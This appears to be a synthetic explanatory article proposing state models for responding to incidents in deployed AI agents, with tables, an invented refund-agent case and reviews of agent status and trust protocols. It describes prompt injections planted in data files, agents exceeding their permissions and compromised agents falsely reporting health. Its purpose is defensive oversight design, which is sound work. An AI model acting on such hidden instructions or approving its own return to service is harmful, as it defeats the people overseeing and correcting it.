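# State models for incident response in deployed AI systems

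## What is an AI incident, and why describe the response in states?

Incident response is the organised work of detecting a problem in a computer system, stopping the harm, repairing the system and returning it to use. The practice began in computer security, and *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) is among the papers that proposed applying it to artificial intelligence. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. A state model is one way to organise the response. At any time the incident has one recorded condition, such as "suspected" or "contained", and that condition determines who may do what.

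### The parts of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system includes a model, which is a trained network that turns an input into text, an image or a decision. The operator adds a prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent with every request, and data sources, from which software retrieves documents to add to the request. Many systems have a memory, which keeps notes from one session to the next. Many also have tools, which are software functions for searching a database, sending an email or placing an order, and credentials, the passwords and keys that give those tools access to other systems. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. Monitors, which can be people or programs such as classifiers that score text for harmful content, watch the inputs, outputs and actions for signs of trouble.

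Problems can start in any of these parts, and different companies may own them. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. One company adapts another's language model for a call centre, and a third deploys it with a file of frequently asked questions as its data source. The file contains an indirect prompt injection (a hidden command planted in material that the model reads), and the chatbot starts telling customers that all returns are free. The two upstream companies find nothing wrong on their side, because the model still works as it did before and the fault is in the file.

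### Events, alerts and incidents

Much of the vocabulary of incident response comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published revision 2 of its guide in August 2012 and replaced it with revision 3 in April 2025. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. The term "cybersecurity incident" is narrower and covers only occurrences that jeopardise, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system, or that violate or threaten to violate the law or security policy.

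That definition covers an AI system that an attacker has taken over, but it fits poorly when a chatbot gives a patient wrong medical information and there is no attacker. *Incident response for AI* (2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, argues that some AI harms, such as dangerous instructions and content that targets particular groups, do not fit the traditional categories cleanly. A team without categories for such harms files them under "other" and loses the information. This is a reason to define an AI incident by harm, near-harm and breaches of authorised limits. Under this definition, an agent that opens payroll files outside its permissions has caused an incident even if nothing bad follows.

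An alert is evidence from a monitor, a user or an outside party that something may be wrong. The older NIST guide, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), notes that an organisation may receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day from its intrusion sensors. Many are false. Even an accurate alert need not mean an incident, since a server can crash through human error as well as through an attack, and the guide says that deciding whether an event is an incident is sometimes a matter of judgement. Somebody therefore has to decide whether an alert is an incident, and the organisation has to know that they have decided.

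### The NIST life cycle, in 2012 and 2025

Cichonski and colleagues divided incident response into four phases and drew them as a cycle, in which lessons from one incident are used to prepare for the next. Revision 3 calls this the previous model and maps it onto the six "Functions" of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk.

| Phase (2012) | Work in that phase | Functions (2025) |
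|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Train and equip a team; apply controls that keep incidents few | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Find signs of trouble, judge whether an incident has occurred, estimate its scope | Detect, Identify (improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Stop the spread, remove malware and close the holes it used, return systems to normal operation | Respond, Recover, Identify (improvement) |
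| Post-incident activity | Review the response; report the cause, the cost and the steps against a repeat | Identify (improvement) |

When NIST drew the cycle, Nelson and colleagues explain, incidents were relatively rare and narrow in scope, and recovery usually took a day or two. A separate team could handle each incident from beginning to end and review it afterwards. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until the end to share its lessons will share them too late. In the new model, Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous work that supports it, and improvement draws on all six functions at all times.

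Revision 3 is also less of a manual than its predecessor. Nelson and colleagues judged that technical procedures now change too often and vary too much for one static publication, and they let organisations use whichever life cycle suits them. The Japan AI Safety Institute has done so, perhaps unintentionally. It holds that the four phases remain valid for AI systems, although the measures within each phase will change. It cites revision 3 for these phases, but they come from the 2012 edition. The error does little to weaken its argument, because the work that the phases describe still has to be done under either edition.

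### Phases and states

A phase names the work people are doing, while a state records what they have established about the incident and what they may do as a result. The distinction matters because phases overlap. Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm first but to investigate while containment is still under way. Cichonski and colleagues observe that responders often return to detection during eradication to check whether malware has infected more machines. A team can therefore be working on three phases in the same afternoon, and a manager would learn little from a list of them about whether customers may use the service again.

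A lift in an office building has three states: in service, out of service and under test. A transition is a permitted move from one state to another, such as from "under test" to "in service". Its entry condition is what must be true before the move, and who must confirm it. For the lift to enter service, it must have passed its load test and an inspector must have signed the certificate. An invariant is a rule that must hold in every state. For example, the lift must never travel with its doors open, whether it is carrying passengers, a mechanic or nobody. While the lift is under test, a mechanic may measure cables or replace a motor, but passengers may not use it until the inspector signs the certificate.

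Parts of such a model already exist in the NIST guides. The 2012 edition recommends a tracking system that records each incident's current status (new, in progress, forwarded for investigation, resolved) separately from the four phases. Revision 3 adds several decisions that work much like entry conditions. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations declare an incident when adverse events meet defined criteria, and apply separate criteria for starting recovery. They treat containment and eradication as different outcomes. They also recommend that responders remedy the root causes, check restored systems before production use, and declare recovery over only when defined criteria are met. Their advice on preserving the integrity of incident records would make a natural invariant that nobody alters the logs of an open incident, whatever its state.

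Both editions of the guide recommend a written policy on who may disconnect or shut down equipment, but neither ties those powers to an incident's recorded status, leaving each organisation to make that link. The status "in progress" can describe harm that stopped an hour ago or harm that is still spreading. A state model for AI incidents would explicitly link authority to status. Its states could be, in order, suspected, declared, contained, recovery candidate, restored and decommissioned. No published standard appears to use all six names.

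NIST gave up its neat cycle because real incidents had become long and untidy, and a sequence of states might bring the false neatness back. This objection is sound against any model that dictates the order of the work. It is weaker against one that sets conditions on only a few consequential moves, such as the return to normal use, and lets people investigate, filter and repair in whatever order they need. Even then, somebody has to update the record in the middle of an emergency, and colleagues who act on a stale entry may do more damage than colleagues who have no entry at all.

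### What makes AI incidents harder to place

Responders to an ordinary software fault reproduce the failure, find the defect, patch it, and rerun the same input to confirm that the patch works. Microsoft holds that AI breaks this method, because a prompt that yields harmful output today may yield something else tomorrow. Ordinary software can also behave inconsistently, as with timing faults, but for language models variation is the normal case. This variation makes a clean test weaker evidence that a fault is gone. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, a team that runs 100 tests will see no failures about nine times in ten. It would need roughly 3,000 clean tests to reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%. Meanwhile, a service that answers 100,000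 requests a day would produce about 100 failures daily. Microsoft therefore recommends watch periods after each stage of a repair, with sustained testing under varied conditions instead of a single pass.

Causes are also often unclear. In Microsoft's account, bad behaviour can arise from the interaction of training data, later fine-tuning, the user's context and retrieved documents, so investigators narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. Their work is harder because AI services commonly log little and delete logs early to protect privacy, which hides what a user saw or what data the model accessed. If entering a state requires proof of the root cause, that condition may never be met, and Microsoft warns against a process that stalls until the cause is certain. But with no condition about causes, a team could put the same fault back into service.

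Scale is a further difficulty. Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety classifier can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Operators also tend to run many copies of one system, all with the same model and prompt and therefore the same weakness. Stopping 40 of 50 copies is useful, but it does not contain the incident. The record has to cover every copy, including those that customers or partners run, and the operator may not have a full list.

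Memories and retrieved data outlast the session in which the trouble began. In the call-centre case, even if an engineer restarts the chatbot or replaces the model, it will mention free returns again as soon as the software retrieves the same file. Security teams already deal with this kind of problem. NIST's eradication step exists partly to remove what an intruder leaves behind, and Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. In an AI system, however, what remains can be an ordinary sentence in an ordinary document, which a malware scanner is not designed to flag.

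Some actions also cannot be undone. In another of the Japan AI Safety Institute's invented cases, a warehouse agent reads an outside report containing a hidden instruction and starts unauthorised shipments overnight. Stopping the agent does not bring back the goods already shipped. Irreversible harm also occurs in incidents without AI, and Cichonski and colleagues already had a "not recoverable" category for it, with the public posting of stolen data as their example. But an agent with tools and credentials can cause such harm during its normal work, with no intruder present. "Contained" can therefore only mean that the harm is no longer continuing or spreading, and "restored" can only describe the system, not the people it affected.

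Any state model depends on observations accurate enough to identify the current state and on working controls to carry out the actions that state permits. The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts AI systems by observability, or how well people can understand what the system is doing and why, and controllability, or whether they can halt or change it. Operators who can halt a system but cannot understand what it is doing tend to shut down more than necessary. If they cannot halt it, the harm continues even when they understand what is happening.

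At two in the afternoon in the call-centre case, the chatbot is still telling customers that returns are free, and the story is spreading on social media. The engineer on duty needs to know whether she may cut the chatbot off from its question file on her own authority or must first find someone senior. The manager who owns the service needs to know what evidence to ask for before he lets the chatbot answer customers again. Hearing that "containment, eradication and recovery" is under way helps neither of them. They need an agreement, made before the incident, on what each person may do now and what they must show before the next step.

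## What do the six states mean, and which moves between them are allowed?

The table below sets out the six states and two points outside them, normal operation and a closed false alarm. It is a synthesis, not a published standard. Most of its contents come from security practice. Its layout follows *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for large systems of agents, which lists what each stage of an ordinary task means and which stages may come next.

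Four roles share the decisions. The duty responder watches the alerts and makes the first judgement. The incident lead runs the response to one incident. The service owner is responsible for the product during normal operation, and senior management makes the decisions that are hard to reverse. Nelson and colleagues describe a similar division, in which incident handlers verify that an incident has occurred while leadership may keep the authority to shut down or rebuild a critical service. In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles.

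| State | What is known | Entry condition | Who decides on entry | What is permitted | What is recorded | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation (outside the six) | No incident is open | Ordinary release approval, or the end of the watch period after a restoration | Service owner | Full approved use | Routine logs | Suspected |
| Suspected | An alert deserves investigation, but nobody with authority has confirmed an incident | A responder has examined the alert and found it plausible | Duty responder | Investigation; a provisional hold with an expiry time | The alert, the hold, the responder's name | Declared; closed false alarm |
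| Declared | An incident exists and harm may be continuing | The evidence meets criteria written in advance | Incident lead | Emergency powers; containment; early repair work | Criteria met, systems covered, powers used | Contained; closed false alarm |
| Contained | Harm has stopped continuing or spreading; its cause may remain | Checks show that the measures worked on every copy covered | Incident lead | Limited service or none; investigation; repair | Each restriction and its expected end; harm already done | Recovery candidate; decommissioned; declared |
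| Recovery candidate | A possible repair exists, without proof that it works | A repair or replacement is ready, or evidence shows that none is needed; test limits are in place | Incident lead | Tests under restrictions; no normal use | Exact version of every part; test results | Restored; contained; declared; decommissioned |
| Restored | The system has met the recovery criteria | Stated evidence, which someone outside the repair team has reviewed | Service owner | Normal use under closer watch | Evidence, approver, length of the watch | Normal operation; suspected; declared |
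| Decommissioned | The operator has withdrawn the system for good | Management has approved the withdrawal and engineers have removed all access | Senior management | Keeping records; no operation | Reasons, access removed, location of the logs | None |
| Closed false alarm (outside the six) | The alert had a harmless explanation | Somebody can state that explanation | Duty responder, or the incident lead after a declaration | Whatever was permitted before the alert | The explanation | None; a new alert opens a new record |

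### The published ideas behind each state

The "suspected" state separates noticing a problem from deciding that it is an incident. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same separation for groups of software agents. A monitoring agent that detects a threat can set another agent to "under review", and a coordinator then quarantines that agent, reduces its permissions or returns it to normal. ASP suspends an agent while it is under review. Because many alerts are false, a suspected system in the table instead keeps running unless the responder imposes a provisional hold.

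The "Declared" state is based on Nelson and colleagues' advice to declare incidents against defined criteria. Much of the column on records also comes from their advice to track a summary of each incident, the status and expected time frame of every action, and the next steps. They suggest asking how long each containment measure should last. An emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours, while a temporary one might stay for two weeks.

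The definition of "contained" draws on two sources. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which plans for AI systems that have escaped human control, accepts that such a system may survive containment, but requires responders to end its capacity to operate freely before recovery begins. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes software that plans the response to a network attack. The software tracks six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the attack is contained and whether the evidence is safe, and changes an answer only if an action was effective. The entry condition for "contained" follows the same rule, so revoking a password does not contain an incident if the harm continues by another route.

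The proposal most similar to the recovery candidate comes from telecommunications. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes trust states for the tools that agents use to run mobile networks. A tool that has lost all trust can return only to a restricted state, under supervision, after an operator has approved the move and somebody has addressed the root cause. *STAIR* (2026), another planner for security incidents, likewise lists closing weaknesses before restoring service.

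For "restored", Nelson and colleagues recommend confirming the return to normal with the system's owner and monitoring performance afterwards. "Decommissioned" corresponds to the "deregistered" state of Sharma and colleagues, in which a tool's logs are archived and the tool cannot move to any other state.

It is practical to keep both a single state and the list of yes-or-no facts. The state determines who may do what, and the facts go in the record beneath it. The facts describe the situation better. For example, an attack can be contained while the evidence is still unprotected, which the label "contained" doesn't show. But six facts allow 64 combinations, too many for people to agree in advance on who may do what in each.

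### Permitted moves, forwards and backwards

Most incidents should move through the states in the order the table lists them. An obvious incident may spend less than a minute in "suspected", but the entry is still useful because it shows when somebody first took the alert seriously. Engineers may start repairs while an incident is still "declared", and Nelson and colleagues expect recovery work to begin during the response as well as after it. Only testing a repaired system as a candidate has to wait for containment.

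Several moves return an incident to an earlier state. A contained incident returns to "declared" if the harm resumes or if another affected copy turns up. A recovery candidate that fails its tests returns to "contained", because the cause is still present and the restrictions have held. If the candidate harms someone outside the test, it returns to "declared".

A restored system can also relapse. If a new alert only resembles the old fault, the responder opens a linked record as "suspected". If the incident lead can already confirm that it is the same fault, she declares an incident at once, because most of the investigation is already done. If the alert turns out to be a false alarm, the linked record can be closed without cancelling the approval that put the system back into use.

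Systems should move quickly into more restrictive states and slowly out of them. Sharma and colleagues let a tool drop from "trusted" to "monitored" immediately, but by default it needs 14 days without an anomaly to return. They also set an observation period that starts at 7 days and doubles with each later loss of trust, up to 56 days. These defaults are illustrative and not backed by evidence from a live network, but longer observation after repeated failures suits restored systems, because a second relapse suggests that the team misunderstood the first.

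### Forbidden moves

An incident may not go from "contained" directly to "restored". This rule prevents a team from returning a fault to service just because its symptoms have disappeared. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves over time, treats blocking an event, repairing an object and repairing everything derived from that object as different outcomes. A high rate of blocked attacks is therefore not evidence of full recovery. According to the survey, anyone who claims full recovery must identify what the fault influenced, test whether that influence is gone, and disclose what still cannot be inspected.

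For the same reason, an incident that has reached "contained" cannot close as a false alarm. Otherwise a team in a hurry could relabel it to skip the tests. If the alarm was false, the tests should not take long.

A required intermediate state offers little protection if an incident can pass through it in a second. Sharma and colleagues forbid a direct move from "restricted" to "trusted", but when an operator changes the policy and has switched on automatic recovery, a tool with a high enough score can go through "monitored" and reach "trusted" in one pass. The log records every step, but nobody has watched the tool in between. The protection therefore has to come from the entry condition, which here is evidence about a particular repair.

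An alert must not lead directly to "decommissioned". Without this rule, a false or forged alert could permanently remove a useful service and perhaps the evidence with it. Sharma and colleagues apply a similar rule to withdrawing trust, which takes at least three moves and, by default, 28 hours. Waiting that long would be expensive if an agent were giving away money. The wait is acceptable only for decommissioning, because a provisional hold or containment can stop the harm within minutes.

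Finally, the affected system may not approve any of its own moves between states. Otherwise, a compromised or faulty agent could report that it is healthy and return to service. Gosmar and colleagues' protocol ranks operators above guardrails (programs that screen an agent's behaviour) and guardrails above the agent. Only an equal or higher authority can lift a restriction. An agent may still report a problem with itself, and this is treated like any other alert.

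Gosmar and colleagues allow software acting on a human's behalf to hold the operator's rank, so this ranking does not guarantee that a person decides. If that software runs on the same model or reads the same memory as the agent under investigation, it may share the fault. The ban should therefore extend to any reviewer that depends on the suspect component. Software can help enforce the list of moves, as Gosmar and colleagues' status server does by rejecting invalid transitions, but it cannot determine whether the evidence behind a valid transition is sound.

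### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer customers by web chat and phone. The agent may refund up to £150 without approval. At 09:00 on a Monday, the shop releases a new prompt, which says that customers with late deliveries are due a refund. Its author means the £5 delivery fee, but the agent starts refunding whole orders.

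At 10:10 a payments monitor raises an alert because refunds over the past hour are four times the usual number. The duty responder reads three of the refund conversations and records the incident as suspected at 10:14. All three took place in the web chat, so she imposes a provisional hold there. Chat refunds above £20 now wait for a person to review them, and the hold lapses at 11:14 unless someone declares an incident.

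The incident lead finds the same error on the telephone line. At 10:32 she declares an incident covering both channels, and at 10:36 she uses her emergency powers to withdraw the agent's payment credential without the service owner's approval. The payment company is still processing refunds that the agent had queued, so money keeps leaving and the state stays at "declared". The finance team cancels the queue at 10:49, and at 10:55, after six minutes without a payment, the lead records the incident as contained. By then 63 customers have received £4,410 in total when the shop owed them £315. The agent can no longer pay anyone, so it can keep answering questions about opening hours.

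An engineer restores the old prompt. At 13:20 the lead accepts this version as a recovery candidate, to be tested on made-up orders with no access to real payments. By 14:05 it has tried to refund too much in 7 of 200 test conversations. The agent's memory still contains notes from the morning, such as "late delivery, refunded in full", which now influence its answers. The lead returns the incident to "contained".

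The engineers save a copy of the memory as evidence, then remove every note written since 09:00. The second candidate, ready at 16:30, combines this cleaned memory with the old prompt. By 09:30 on Tuesday it has completed 3,000 test conversations without a wrong refund. A finance reviewer who took no part in the repair then checks the results. At 10:00 the service owner approves normal use, the engineers return the payment credential, and the state becomes "restored". After two weeks with no recurrence, the owner closes the incident and the agent returns to normal operation.

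In the other ending, the second candidate also fails. The engineers find that months of older notes mix correct refunds with wrong ones, and they cannot tell them apart. Deleting the whole memory would remove the customer history that made the agent useful, so at 15:00 on Tuesday the operations director decides to withdraw the agent. The state does not change yet, because the agent's accounts still exist. The engineers delete its credentials, disconnect it from the chat and the telephone line, and archive the logs. At 17:40 the director records the agent as decommissioned, and from then on staff handle refunds themselves. A later agent would be a new system and would need its own approval, even if the shop gave it the same name.

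### What a state attaches to

A state belongs to an incident, and the incident's record lists the systems it covers. That list should be based on the likely cause. In the refund case, the incident covers both channels that use the new prompt. If the cause were a note in one agent's private memory, the incident would cover only that agent. If it were a defect in the model, the incident could extend to every product built on that model version, including other companies' products.

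Authority does not extend that far. The shop cannot stop another company's chatbot, and the model's developer may be unable to see the shop's refunds. Each keeps its own record and has to inform the other. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the contract specify what a supplier may do on a customer's behalf, such as immediately deactivating a service to contain an incident. The protocol from Gosmar and colleagues is limited in the same way. A quarantine applies to one agent, a status server covers one deployment, and the current draft does not settle how to combine several servers.

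Listing too few systems is dangerous, as the refund case showed when the first provisional hold missed the telephone line. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue on them indefinitely. But listing too many stops healthy services, so one compromise is to declare the incident where there is evidence of harm and mark as suspected any other system that shares the probable cause.

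A simulation by Sharma and colleagues gives some evidence of how well this works. Their method lowers the trust score of every tool that depends on a faulty one, halving the penalty at each step away from the fault. In 200 runs with planted faults, about 68% of the tools it restricted were actually affected, and it caught about 92% of all affected tools. If those figures held outside the simulation, roughly one restriction in three would be a mistake, which is tolerable for a short hold on suspicion but hard to defend for a full declaration.

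The record also has to name versions, because the service owner's approval covers one combination of model, prompt, memory, data and tools. If the developer updates the model after the tests, the shop is running a system that nobody has tested. If the web chat passes while the telephone line fails, the lead should split the record in two, because a single state would be wrong for one of them.

### Two incidents in one system

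At noon on the same Monday, a customer reports that the refund agent read out somebody else's address. Because the fault and the harm are different from those in the first incident, the incident lead opens a second record. The agent may then perform only the actions allowed under both incidents.

At 10:00 on Tuesday, the refund incident reaches "restored" and the agent may pay refunds again. But the address incident is still contained, which blocks the agent's access to customer orders. The agent cannot calculate a refund without looking up the order, so it continues to answer questions about opening hours.

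This result does not depend on the order in which the incidents arrived. Sharma and colleagues prove something similar for their trust scores, where subtracting the penalties for simultaneous faults in any order gives the same total. Unlike a single score, though, two records show which fault has been repaired.

The rule limits what the agent may do, but it does not stop one repair from undoing another. Restoring the old prompt fixes the refunds but might remove a privacy instruction that the new prompt contained. A recovery candidate therefore has to pass the tests for every open incident on the system, including those another team is handling.

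Two incident records may also turn out to have the same cause. To avoid counting a fault twice, Sharma and colleagues group penalties that arise within 60 seconds of the same action and concern the same piece of equipment. A faulty note in an agent's memory could cause incidents weeks apart, too far apart for such a window to group them, so people have to decide when to merge records. The merged record should keep both histories and take the more restrictive of their two states.

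## How do published state models for AI agents differ?

The six-state table gives each incident one state and puts everything else, such as the restrictions in force, in the record beneath it. Other models divide this information differently. The Agent Status Protocol gives an agent several states at once. A trust model from the network equipment maker Ericsson assigns each tool one of several ordered levels. Some planners that handle network attacks track recovery with yes-or-no flags. The choice of model matters most in the first minutes of an incident, when an operator may want to restrict an agent before anyone knows whether it has done anything wrong.

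### Five dimensions in the Agent Status Protocol

Gosmar and colleagues published version 0.1 of the protocol in October 2026 as a proposal, which no standards body has reviewed. Agents send short messages about their condition to a status server, and dashboards and other programs read the current picture from it. The messages carry states but never prompts or answers, so the server does not become a second store of sensitive text. An agent has a value in each of five dimensions:

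| Dimension | What it describes | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is running and taking work | 12 | Idle, busy, paused, crashed |
| Health | How well it is working | 9 | Healthy, rate-limited, stalled |
| Task | The progress of each job | 14 | Working, awaiting approval, failed |
| Floor | Its turn to speak in each conversation | 8 | Requesting the floor, has the floor |
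| Governance | Any restriction or review | 5 | Normal, sandboxed, quarantined, policy-violation, under-review |

The dimensions usually change independently, so an agent can be busy, healthy and quarantined at the same time. Older agent platforms tracked only an agent's lifecycle, so they could not record this combination.

The server checks for failures itself instead of relying on agents to report them. Each agent is supposed to send a signal at a fixed interval, and the server marks an agent as unreachable after two and a half intervals without one. An agent may also report how many steps of work it has completed. If that count stops rising during a task, the server can mark the agent as stalled. Neither check detects an agent that an attacker has taken over, because the agent can keep sending normal signals indefinitely.

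The optional governance dimension deals with such agents. "Sandboxed" means the agent works with reduced permissions, and "quarantined" means it is isolated after anomalous behaviour. "Policy-violation" records an attempt at a forbidden action. "Under-review" means the agent is suspended until an operator has examined it. An agent may also set its own governance state, but its reports rank below those of guardrails and operators.

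### From alert to quarantine

In an example from Gosmar and colleagues, a monitoring agent suspects that a hidden instruction has taken over a summarizing agent. The monitor sets the summarizer's state to "under-review", with a short reason code and a confidence of 0.92. The coordinator, which has the operator's rank, compares this alert with those from other monitors and with the summarizer's health and tasks before deciding. It may also question the summarizer directly.

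The server only publishes the state, so other programs have to enforce the decision. The software that runs the conversation takes away the writer's turn to speak, and schedulers stop sending the writer work. The operator may also revoke the credential that the writer uses to report to the server. A scheduler that ignores the server's message will keep sending work to a quarantined agent.

A second example has no coordinator, so a single guardrail quarantines the agent directly. This is faster, but a false alert isolates a healthy agent without a second check. With a coordinator, however, a suspended agent could wait indefinitely if the coordinator fails, because the draft sets no time limit on a review. An agent under a provisional hold does not have this problem.

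The governance dimension holds only one value, and under the order of authority, a monitor may not clear a state that an operator has set. If an operator has sandboxed an agent and a monitor then sees signs of a new attack, the monitor cannot replace "sandboxed" with "under-review", so the agent's state does not show the new suspicion. If the operator makes the change instead, the state no longer shows that the agent was sandboxed. The draft also leaves unclear whether a monitor may tighten an operator's restriction, for example from sandboxed to quarantined.

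Gosmar and colleagues report no measurements. They leave for future work a simulation of how quickly an alert leads to a quarantine visible to every observer. The protocol provides a useful vocabulary and plausible rules, but nobody has yet shown that it shortens incidents.

### Ericsson's ladder of trust

Sharma and colleagues designed their model for mobile networks in which one supplier's agents use another supplier's tools. If the second supplier restricts a faulty tool, the first may never hear of it. The model gives each tool one state that every supplier can read:

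| State | What the tool may do | Usual way in | Default waiting time before entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Work under extra monitoring, possibly including changes to the network | Registration | None |
| Trusted | Everything within its remit | Few anomalies while learning | 7 days in Learning |
| Monitored | The same, under closer observation | Score below 70 | None |
| Restricted | Read data only | Score below 50 | 24 hours in Monitored |
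| Revoked | Nothing | Score below 20 | 4 hours in Restricted |
| Deregistered | Nothing, permanently | An operator confirms removal | None |

The score starts at 100 and falls as penalties accumulate:

score = max(0, 100 − Σ *wᵢpᵢ*)

Each penalty *pᵢ* runs from 0 to 100, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. The penalties cover drift from approved settings, access outside the tool's remit, worse network performance, inconsistent recommendations and recent anomalies.

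In the paper's example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty update, and its recommendations drift. The drift penalty of 60, weighted at 0.3, lowers the tool's score by 18 to 82. Worse network performance lowers it by another 10 points and an anomaly by 3, which brings it to 69. Because this is below 70, the tool becomes Monitored. It needs a score of at least 80 to become Trusted again, and the gap between the two thresholds stops it from switching back and forth after every small change.

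In Sharma and colleagues' model, a Trusted tool cannot move directly to Restricted or Revoked. However far its score falls in one event, it moves only to Monitored, and any further move has to wait. If the score recovers during the wait, the pending move is cancelled. The aim is to prevent a brief disturbance, such as planned maintenance, from disabling a useful tool.

### Would the waiting times delay urgent containment?

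Monitored tools keep all their permissions, so a trusted tool that begins to make harmful changes can continue for at least 24 hours. At two calls a minute, the average rate in the paper's simulation, agents would call it 2,880 times in that period. An operator who decides to revoke a restricted tool must wait until it has been restricted for four hours. But a tool that commits a critical violation while in Learning goes straight to Revoked. The model can therefore stop a new tool faster than an established one, even though more of the network probably depends on the established tool.

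The state model blocks nothing until the tool is Restricted, but agents that use the tool can react sooner. In the paper's example, another supplier's agent learns that the tool has moved to Monitored and immediately stops following its recommendations. This is sensible, though the model doesn't require it.

Sharma and colleagues do provide an indirect override. When an operator changes the policy that sets the thresholds, the software rechecks every tool under that policy and ignores the waiting times. A trusted tool with a score of 45 then moves through Monitored to Restricted in one pass. The operator has to edit a policy during an emergency, and a stricter threshold may also restrict healthy tools that share that threshold.

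The override also depends on the score. The restriction threshold must be lower than two others, neither of which can exceed 100, so with whole numbers it can be at most 98. An operator therefore cannot restrict a tool with a perfect score in this way, even after seeing it misbehave. A tool can also misbehave and keep a high score. In one of the paper's illustrations, a tool loses 15 points for accessing equipment outside its remit. It would fall from 100 to 85 and remain Trusted, although acting outside authorised limits is enough to count as an incident.

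Each tool also has a separate lifecycle field with the values active, suspended and archived. "Suspended" could serve as an emergency stop, but Sharma and colleagues do not specify who may set it or what it blocks. It would be simpler to let a tool move immediately from Trusted to Restricted, with the restriction lapsing after an hour unless an operator confirms it. This would keep most of the protection against false alarms, since a mistaken restriction would last only an hour.

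### What the proofs and simulations establish

Sharma and colleagues prove that no tool can make a move outside the permitted list. The proof checks each state in turn and relies on the software to discard any event that doesn't match a permitted move. This guarantees that tools can't take shortcuts, but "safe" here means only that a tool keeps to the permitted moves. A tool could damage the network for a day while in the Monitored state and still count as safe.

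The paper's claim that every tool's state matches its score after a policy change is also wrong as stated. Scores from 50 to 79 count as Monitored, but the procedure demotes a Trusted tool only if its score is below 70, so a tool with a score of 75 stays Trusted. The error is small and simple to fix, but it shows how easily mistakes enter even a six-state model, which supports the plan to check this one with formal verification software.

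Their main simulation covers 15 agents and 30 tools from three suppliers, in 1,000 runs of 72 simulated hours each. Faults occur at random, about one every two hours. Four arrangements differ in how suppliers learn about a fault:

| Arrangement | Average number of services affected |
|---|---|
| No trust model | 7.71 |
| Each supplier keeps its own trust model | 3.82 |
| The same, with private links between pairs of suppliers | 3.24 |
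| Shared model with standard notifications | 3.01 |

Most of the improvement occurs even without the shared model. The shared model's main advantage over private links is that each supplier builds one interface instead of one for every partner.

There are two reasons to treat the numbers with caution. The average detection time falls from three hours without a trust model to 55 milliseconds with the shared one, but the simulation drew these times from preset delays. The paper also describes the count of affected services as the detection delay multiplied by the rate of calls. At two calls a minute, a delay of 55 milliseconds would give almost zero, not the reported 3.01.

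The more serious omission for containment is any harm that a tool does during its 24 hours as Monitored. The count covers only the time before other suppliers receive a notification, so the simulation cannot show whether the waiting times are justified. Sharma and colleagues also leave a comparison with a simpler three-state model for later, so there is no evidence yet that the intermediate steps improve on a shorter list.

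### Recovery as six yes-or-no flags

A ladder assumes that events come in a certain order. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, avoid this assumption. Their software suggests how to respond to an attack on a computer network, and it records progress as six flags:

*s* = (contained, assessed, evidence preserved, attacker evicted, hardened, restored)

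Each of the six flags is 0 or 1, and all start at 0. The recovery time *T* is the first step at which all six are 1. The flags can change in any order, and one action can change several. For example, filtering out a flood of hostile traffic may contain the attack and evict the attacker.

At each step, the software proposes three actions, predicts how each would change the flags, and chooses the one with the shortest predicted path to full recovery. On logs from 25 published incidents, Hammar and colleagues report recovery times, measured in actions rather than hours, up to 22% shorter than those of much larger language models.

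Flags suit planning because a planner needs to know which work remains. But their definition allows a record in which services are restored while the attacker still has access, so an operator who used flags to control a live system would have to forbid such combinations.

Hammar and colleagues' definition allows for setbacks before the plan is complete, since a flag describes the present and could return to 0. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* uses the same six flags but does not allow this, because the language model that updates them is instructed never to change a flag from true back to false.

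Suppose responders disconnect an infected server and the model sets "contained" to true. The next day the attacker returns with a stolen password. The flag stays true, and the planner goes on to the remaining flags as though the attack were still contained. If all six flags were already true, the plan would have ended. When the alerts that arrive differ from those it predicted, the software revises its estimate of the attacker's tactics and makes a new plan, but it still cannot change a flag back to false.

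The rule is understandable in a planner because it stops a simulated recovery from looping, which makes it easier to compare possible actions by length. But it is a serious defect in a record of what has happened to a real system, because relapses are among the events that responders most need to see.

*STAIR* takes the opposite approach. It keeps a graph of the affected machines and files, the attacker's actions and the defenders' responses. After each step, its software recalculates the current stage from the graph, and it can return to an earlier stage when new evidence reopens a problem. *STAIR* argues that a running service does not prove an incident is over, because stolen credentials or a backdoor may remain. The system scored 0.95 for overall defence on its held-out test cases, about 10% more than its strongest competitor. That score reflects the whole design, so it is only indirect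 evidence that returning to earlier stages helps.

### One state or several dimensions?

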